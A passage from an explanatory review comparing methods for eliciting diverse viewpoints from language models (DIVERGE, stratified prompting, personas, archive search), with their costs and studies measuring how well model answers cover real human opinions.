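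The results also depend on the questions. On the everyday requests, GPT-5.1 produced a larger share of distinct claims with DIVERGE than with verbalized sampling (0.770 compared with 0.675), at almost the same quality. With Qwen, the shares were equal, but DIVERGE scored higher for quality (3.52 compared with 3.09).

Hu and colleagues also combine variety and quality into a single score, on which DIVERGE comes first with every model on both datasets. Before combining the two measures, they rescale each so that the worst method on a question gets 0 and the best gets 1. This makes it hard to see how close some of the results are, because a gap in quality from 4.6 to 4.9 counts as much as a gap from 2 to 5 would.

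List items are also shorter than full answers, which affects the quality ratings. List prompting and verbalized sampling had to fit ten answers into one reply, whereas DIVERGE wrote each one separately. The judge was told to consider whether an answer explains its claims, and a short item has little room for that. A fairer comparison, which Hu and colleagues did not run, would use the two-step list prompt suggested earlier and write a full answer separately for each viewpoint.

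The measure of variety has a similar problem because it is the share of claims that are distinct, not the number. Ten answers that make one claim each score 0.80 if eight of the claims are distinct. Ten answers that make five claims each score only 0.50 if 25 of the 50 claims are distinct, although they contain about three times as many different claims. The measure may therefore understate the usefulness of long independent answers that each cover several positions.

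Some IssueBench requests also specify the stance, such as "Write 100 words on Donald Trump being a bad person". Answers that follow such a request can differ only in their reasons, so the results are weaker evidence about variety of stance.

Further comparisons help explain where the gains come from. Web search alone did not add variety. On IssueBench, GPT-5.1's share of distinct claims was 0.40 with ordinary retrieval and 0.43 without it. On the everyday requests, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini retrieved documents together with a simpler prompt:

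| Method | Distinct claims | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with list prompting | 0.83 | 3.28 |
| Retrieval with iterative prompting | 0.61 | 4.33 |
| DIVERGE | 0.82 | 4.34 |

Iterative prompting with retrieval produces answers as good as DIVERGE's but less varied, which suggests that DIVERGE's variety comes from explicitly choosing the next viewpoint. Removing either the web search or the final revision lowered the quality of DIVERGE's answers.

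Asking for a missing viewpoint can also lead the model away from the question. Hu and colleagues examined 30 low-quality answers and found that 40% had drifted from what the user wanted, 30% were too general and 17% focused on a minor aspect. For example, the model wrote about heatwaves when asked about security concerns when traveling to Italy. On a contested question, the later rounds might produce side issues that nobody in the debate considers important. Two people checked the viewpoints generated for 50 questions and found at least four distinct, meaningful ones for each, but this doesn't show that all ten were worth having.

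### Dividing up the answers beforehand

In stratified prompting, the model divides up the possible answers before it writes any. Wong, Orlovskiy and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleStrat*, took the idea from pollsters, who sample separately from each part of a population so that no part goes missing. Their method has three steps:

1. The model proposes questions that would each split the possible answers roughly in half. For "Name a US state", one such question is whether the state lies east or west of the Mississippi.
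2. The model estimates the share of valid answers on each side of every split.
3. For each run, a program picks one side of each split at random, in proportion to those shares, and adds the choices to the prompt.

Each combination of sides is called a stratum. If ρ(l) is the probability of picking stratum l, the probability of an answer s is

P(s) = Σ_l ρ(l) · P(s | prompt for stratum l)

The model's tendencies now affect only the choice within a stratum. On compulsory voting, suppose the only split is whether citizens should have any duty to take part, and the program picks each side half the time. Voluntary voting then drops from 90% of answers to 50%. If the other three stances keep their relative proportions, they rise to 35%, 10% and 5%. Ten answers would then contain 3.0 distinct stances on average instead of 1.8.

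Wong and colleagues tested the method only on questions with short factual answers. When they asked GPT-4o 100 times to name one of the Great Lakes, at a temperature of 1.5, it answered Huron once and never Ontario. With stratified prompting, it named all five lakes. The share of valid answers found in 100 runs rose by about 0.2 on a hand-picked set of questions, but by at most 0.05 on questions generated from a database.

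The method needs no starting answers or hand-made axes, which Wong and colleagues present as an advantage over MAP-Elites. Its results depend on how well the model chooses the splits. The researchers warn that the splits may reflect biases about race or gender and advise checking them in important uses. The splits are in plain language, so a user can read and edit them.

Extra splits, like extra axes in an archive, can also create combinations that make no sense, because the program multiplies the shares as if the splits were independent. Of the four stances on voting, one rejects any duty to vote and two include a duty to vote at every election. If each point had its own split, one prompt in eight (1/4 × 1/2) would ask for an answer that rejects any duty to vote but also includes a duty to vote at every election.

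A decision tree can avoid such combinations. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) introduces GROOT, a method in which each path through a tree of decisions leads to a different approach. Any two paths split at a decision the model has marked as important. In the voting example, the choice of which elections to include could appear only on branches that accept a duty to vote.

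*Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026) describes two other ways of planning answers before writing them. In one, the model lists several outlines in a single reply, then writes an answer from each. Each outline has four to six keywords on matters such as perspective, tone and focus. In the other, the model lists several dimensions with possible values for each, and every outline takes one value per dimension.

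Four dimensions with four values each give 256 outlines, but if only one dimension concerns the position taken, those outlines contain just four positions. For contested questions, restricting the dimensions to stances and reasons would be better.

A simpler version skips the list and has the model sample one short plan at a raised temperature, then write the answer in a separate call. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) uses this as a baseline for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, with a temperature of 1.2 for the plan. Because the plans are sampled independently, several may defend voluntary voting.

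### Storing prompts in an archive

A full archive search can also store prompts. *Algorithmic Prompt Generation for Diverse Human-like Teaming and Communication* (Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of search to produce varied teamwork in a two-player cooking game. A language model controlled each player, guided by a prompt describing that player's personality.

Each cell of the archive held a pair of personality prompts. The descriptors were differences in how often the two players grilled meat, chopped onions and served dishes, and quality was the team's score. In each round, a separate model rewrote a stored pair to shift the players' behavior in a random direction, such as more chopping by the first player. The new pair played the game four times, and the program used the median result to assign the pair to a cell and decide whether to keep it.

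With 100 pairs of prompts, the search filled more cells than a model that wrote 100 variations on the same starting pair. Coverage was 35.3% compared with 29.8% in an open kitchen where the players could not communicate, and 13.2% compared with 5.8% in a kitchen that forced them to pass ingredients to each other. The search also did better on features of behavior that it had not tried to vary. But the simpler method received no instructions about which differences mattered, so part of the gain may come from those instructions rather than the archive.

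Srikanth and colleagues also had 54 people play the game in pairs, some with a voice link and some without. They compared the effects of communication on four measures in each of four kitchens, and the simulated teams changed in the same direction as the human teams in 12 of the 16 cases. The effect on the human teams' scores was not statistically significant in any single kitchen, which weakens this evidence.

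A search suits this problem because, as with robot designs, nobody can tell from a personality prompt how many onions a player will chop. Similarly, a user may not know which persona will raise which argument on a contested question. The user could put the voting question to many personas, keep the one that gave the best answer in each cell, and write variations on those personas. A variation on the civics teacher might be a school principal who makes a better case for the first-election rule. But those two personas might give the same answer on inheritance tax, so the user would have to fill the archive again for each new question.

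## Costs, and what each method still misses

Refilling an archive for every new question is expensive. A list prompt takes one model call, and ten personas take ten, as do ten independent answers or ten rounds of iterative prompting. In each round of an archive search, one call writes an answer, another scores its quality, and each descriptor needs a further call. With d descriptors, a run of N rounds takes about

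calls = N × (1 + 1 + d)

The table shows this formula's results for three searches from *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*. These are estimates, since a program could make fewer calls by asking the judge for several scores at once.

| Search | Rounds | Descriptors | Cells | Estimated calls | Calls per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions, one axis | 2,000 | 1 | 20 | 6,000 | 300 |
| Stories, two axes | 5,000 | 2 | 100 | 20,000 | 200 |
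| Poems, genre and tone | 200 | 2 | 25 | 800 | 32 |

Judging a text usually takes less compute than writing one because the judge replies with only a word or a number. But the opinion search still writes 2,000 texts and keeps at most 20. Targeted prompting could cover the nine-cell voting grid in nine calls. Making eight attempts per cell and scoring each one would raise that to 144 calls.

### Prices for ten answers

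Hu and colleagues measured the cost of getting ten answers to one question. Their method, DIVERGE, keeps a list of viewpoints and searches the web for each new one. Ordinary retrieval also searches the web but doesn't ask for a new viewpoint. The figures are averages over GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, with one request running at a time.

| Method | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|
| List prompting | $0.010 | 39 seconds |
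| Verbalized sampling | $0.012 | 38 seconds |
| Ordinary retrieval | $0.074 | 1,846 seconds |
| Independent sampling | $0.120 | 330 seconds |
| Iterative prompting | $0.137 | 205 seconds |
| DIVERGE | $0.175 | 1,863 seconds |

A list of ten items costs slightly less than one independent answer, which averages $0.012. Longer answers remove most of this advantage. A user who first asks for one line per position, then for a full defense of each, would pay about $0.13. Ten personas should cost about $0.12, plus a little for the descriptions.

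Iterative prompting costs more than independent sampling because each request includes all the earlier answers. To produce n answers, the model processes earlier answers n(n − 1)/2 times in total, which is 45 times for ten answers and 1,225 for fifty. This repetition raised the price of the input from about $0.001 to $0.036. Sending a one-line summary of each earlier answer would avoid most of the extra cost.

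Web searches take up most of DIVERGE's half hour, since ordinary retrieval takes almost as long. Independent answers can be generated in parallel, and so can persona answers, which would cut the wait for ten answers to about 33 seconds. Iterative prompting and DIVERGE can't generate answers in parallel because each answer depends on the ones before it. DIVERGE can, however, skip questions that have a single correct answer. When Hu and colleagues added a one-line instruction to stop at such questions, it recognized them 99% of the time.

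An archive run of 2,000 answers would cost $24 before judging, at $0.012 per answer, which is 2,400 times the price of a list. Generating the answers one at a time would take about 18 hours. Shorter answers or a cheaper model would reduce the cost and the time, but an archive search would still cost far more than a list.

### Costs outside the model calls

An archive search also takes people's time, because someone has to choose axes that suit the debate, adjust the cell boundaries and write any starting examples.

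Checking the judge takes more work, because a user with a new kind of question would need to collect fresh human ratings. Hu and colleagues compared their judge's scores with an existing set of 1,500 answers rated by people. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the judge's agreement with the average human rating was 0.54. A single human rater reached 0.61 on the same test, and agreement between pairs of raters was 0.44. They also had the judge rescore every answer with headings and viewpoint labels removed, which made no significant difference.

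Programs that count distinct answers need checking too. Liu and colleagues used one to decide whether two answers meant the same thing, and it matched human labels 79% of the time on its original test and 88% on another 100 pairs.

Reading the results also takes paid time. Ten answers of 300 words take about 12 minutes to read, which costs about $3 if the reader earns $15 an hour, or about 17 times the price of running DIVERGE. For a single question, the price differences between the cheaper methods hardly matter, but a full archive of 100 such answers would take two hours to read.

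### When a search pays for itself

A search becomes affordable when many people use the result. If 10,000 civics students read the same $24 archive on compulsory voting, it costs about a quarter of a cent per student, while a fresh list for each student costs one cent. The archive breaks even with fresh lists at 2,400 readers, and with ten independent answers per reader at 200 readers.

A school can save and reuse a list too, so reuse alone doesn't make an archive the better choice. A more important benefit of saving a set, whichever method produced it, is that an editor can check it once and correct a stereotyped argument or add a missing one. Nobody can do that for answers a model writes separately for each reader. The set will still need updating when the debate changes, such as when a country abolishes its fines for not voting.

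Searching for a program that writes personas takes many more model calls than building an archive, but the finished program can serve many questions. The search by Paglieri and colleagues took about 25 million calls to a small model. That is 25,000 calls per subject if the program is used for 1,000 subjects, which is more than any archive in the table above, but only 25 if it is used for a million. Such a search therefore makes sense mainly when its developers share the program widely.

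### What sampling and lists miss

Repeated sampling mostly produces rewordings of the dominant stance. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured how much of the range of human responses it misses. They split people's responses to a task into two equal samples and counted how many responses in one had a close match in the other. The second human sample matched about 89% of the first. A model sample of the same size matched 35% when the task was to think of unusual uses for an object, 39% for naming unrelated words and 47% for writing Harry Potter fan fiction.

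These figures are averages over five small and medium-sized open models and two temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased the match from 21% to 50% on unusual uses and from 40% to 53% on fan fiction. These gains are larger than those in most of the earlier tests, perhaps because the models were small and many of the answers were short. Few of the additional answers were nonsense. At the higher temperature, 92% of the models' suggested uses were close to something a person had written, compared with 90% of other people's suggestions.

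The models fell furthest behind people on unusual responses. In the fan fiction, they tended to match passages with familiar characters, places and dialogue, and to miss those with fragmentary prose or characters from outside the Harry Potter books. Each model added to a pool helped less than the one before, and the pool never matched one human sample. Yang and colleagues didn't test opinions, and they measured closeness with embeddings, which can rate opposite stances as similar. Still, their results suggest that models are most likely to miss rare positions.

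List prompting reduces repetition, but short items can hide the differences between viewpoints. For example, "Voting should be compulsory because everyone should take part" could summarize the argument that compulsory voting makes politicians court poor voters or the argument that it makes voting a habit, but it doesn't state either reason.

Stating an opinion in the prompt can narrow the answers further. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the prompt disclosed the user's belief, models covered fewer of the views that people had expressed. A question that begins "I think it is outrageous to fine people for not voting" may therefore produce a narrower range of views than the same question without that opening.

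### What personas miss

Persona prompts can elicit almost everything that people mention, but in only a few combinations. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, compared model-written book reviews with real ones from Goodreads. For each book, they grouped similar sentences into topics, then sorted the reviews into five perspectives by their mix of topics.

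With personas, Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the topics in the real reviews, up from 72% with a plain prompt. Its coverage of perspectives rose only from 29% to 34%. GPT-4.1 mini's coverage rose from 41% to 66% of topics and from 36% to 50% of perspectives. Across all five models, no method covered more than 52% of perspectives, while a separate set of real reviews covered 98%.

In this study, a perspective is a mix of topics rather than a stance with its main reason. Two reviewers could discuss the same topics and reach opposite conclusions, and reviews with a similar structure might fall into the same group even if their opinions differed. The personas' star ratings also varied too little, with fewer very high and very low ratings than in the real reviews. GPT-4.1 mini's personas gave an average of 3.48 stars, close to the real average of 3.52, but the standard deviation was 0.70 instead of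 1.30.

A lack of reviews in the training data probably doesn't explain the gap. Majer and colleagues estimate that a text collection used to train one of the model families contains about 150,000 Goodreads reviews, so the models had seen many kinds of review, though not necessarily many of each book in the test.

On political questions, personas may give stereotyped reasons for a position, which you wouldn't see by counting stances. The opinions that come up also differ depending on the format. Yao found that group discussions and single calls produce partly different ones.

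A model can match the overall population and still be wrong about groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose an option. A model that swaps the two groups' shares still gets the overall share of 50% right. A researcher who used personas with this error to study compulsory voting could report the correct national result but attribute each group's views to the other.

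### What archive search misses

An archive search can lose a viewpoint when its axes don't separate that viewpoint from another, as with the blank ballot and the first-election rule on the voting grid. It can also lose views that reject the terms of the question. A proposal to replace elections with citizens chosen by lot doesn't fit well under "for", "mixed" or "against", so it would have to compete in a cell meant for a different kind of view.

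A biased judge or a high minimum score can remove some viewpoints. Keeping a record of rejected answers would let a person check for them.

Selection also cannot supply an argument that the model never writes. Rewriting stored answers may combine familiar ideas into new ones, but a local objection that appears in few texts may never come up. DIVERGE can find some such objections on the web. But Hu and colleagues warn that web search may leave out minority and non-English perspectives and those that search engines index poorly. A user may have to ask the people who hold such views.

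### Comparison with views that people hold

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, tested directly whether people found their own opinions in a model's answer. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States whose mix of ages, genders, ethnic groups and parties resembled the population's. Each participant answered three of 60 questions about politics, religion, work and family. For each question, they wrote a short opinion, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on at least ten opinions from other participants.

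A program grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5. The table gives the share of viewpoints covered, first unweighted, then weighted by the number of people who held each one.

| Answers | Share of viewpoints | Weighted by people |
|---|---|---|
| Covering one viewpoint per question (the largest, when weighted) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
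| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3, the best model | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| All eight models pooled | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The average model covered more than twice as many viewpoints as an answer that satisfied only one group, but it represented fewer people than an answer that satisfied only the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in large groups disagree more about whether an answer represents them, which makes an average rating of 4 harder to reach. Participants could give low ratings to an answer that mentioned their view but presented it badly, so the scores are stricter than a count of the stances an answer mentions.

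Coverage was lower on the 15 political questions (0.22 to 0.36, depending on the model) than on the other 45 (0.37 to 0.49). The best model also depended on the subject. DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the rest, while o4-mini came first on the political questions and second to last on the rest.

These results come from one plain answer per model, so they don't measure what a list prompt, personas or an archive would cover. The pooled score is a better guide to what a set of answers can cover. Eight answers from different models covered far more viewpoints than a single answer did, but still missed 31% of them. Newer models might do better.

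A judge model can partly replace the human ratings. Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each participant's written opinion and ratings of other answers, then had it predict the missing rating on the political questions. Its average error was 0.66 points, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging the person's other ratings. The models' predicted scores mostly put them in the same order as the human ratings did. But the judge gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.33, compared with 0.23 from the human ratings, which moved it from seventh of eight to near the top.

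*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that when one answer includes every viewpoint, adding one group's perspective may lower another group's approval, and that longer answers are harder to read. Giving each viewpoint a separate answer avoids some of this, because a reader can judge one argument without approving of the whole set.

A set of answers can also contain views that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore argue that a test of coverage must check whether real people support the views. If a list on compulsory voting contains all four stances from the earlier example and three invented ones, its coverage is 100%, but real people hold only four of its seven positions, or 57%.

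Measured coverage also depends on whose views are counted. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works published by October 2026 and found only four that met their criteria for testing coverage of the range of human views. All four treated the population as a whole, and none tested separately whether answers covered the disagreements within particular countries or social groups. A method could therefore score well overall and still lose minority views within a group.

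### What a different model can add

Pooling models helps because they miss different things, even though their answers are often similar. Liu and colleagues tested how much a user could gain by choosing the right model for each question. They asked 18 open models to list as many answers as possible to real chatbot requests and collected 50 answers from each. They trained a router, a small program that predicts from the question which model will give the best set of answers. The last column again gives diversity coverage, which is higher for answers that are both distinct and good.

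| Choice of model | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality out of 10 | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model for each question | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |
| Best single model | 42.6 | 3.0 | 23.8% |
| Trained router | 38.1 | 3.6 | 26.3% |
| Ideal choice for each question | 38.8 | 4.5 | 33.0% |

The best single model was one of the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, and it wrote many distinct answers of low quality. Choosing the best model for each question would raise coverage by more than a third. The table shows that this gain comes from better answers, since the number of distinct answers falls. The 33.0% is somewhat too high as a target because it comes from picking the highest of 18 scores after seeing them all, and some of those scores were high by luck.

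The trained router captured about a quarter of the possible gain. On a second set of questions, its lead over the best single model shrank from 2.5 percentage points to 0.7, and the smaller lead could be due to chance. It also did worse than the best single model when Liu and colleagues switched to a prompt that asks for one answer at a time. Training it required about 630,000 answers from 18 models to 700 questions. In use, it took two to three times as long as the small model, mainly because it often chose larger models.

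These results show that the best model for a list varies by question, but they don't rule out getting the same answers from one model with a better prompt. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' pooled answers are stronger evidence that other models can add viewpoints, though the researchers didn't try better prompts either. Splitting the work between two models doesn't reliably help. When Liu and colleagues took 25 of the 50 answers from each of the two best models overall, coverage on the test questions stayed at 23.8%.
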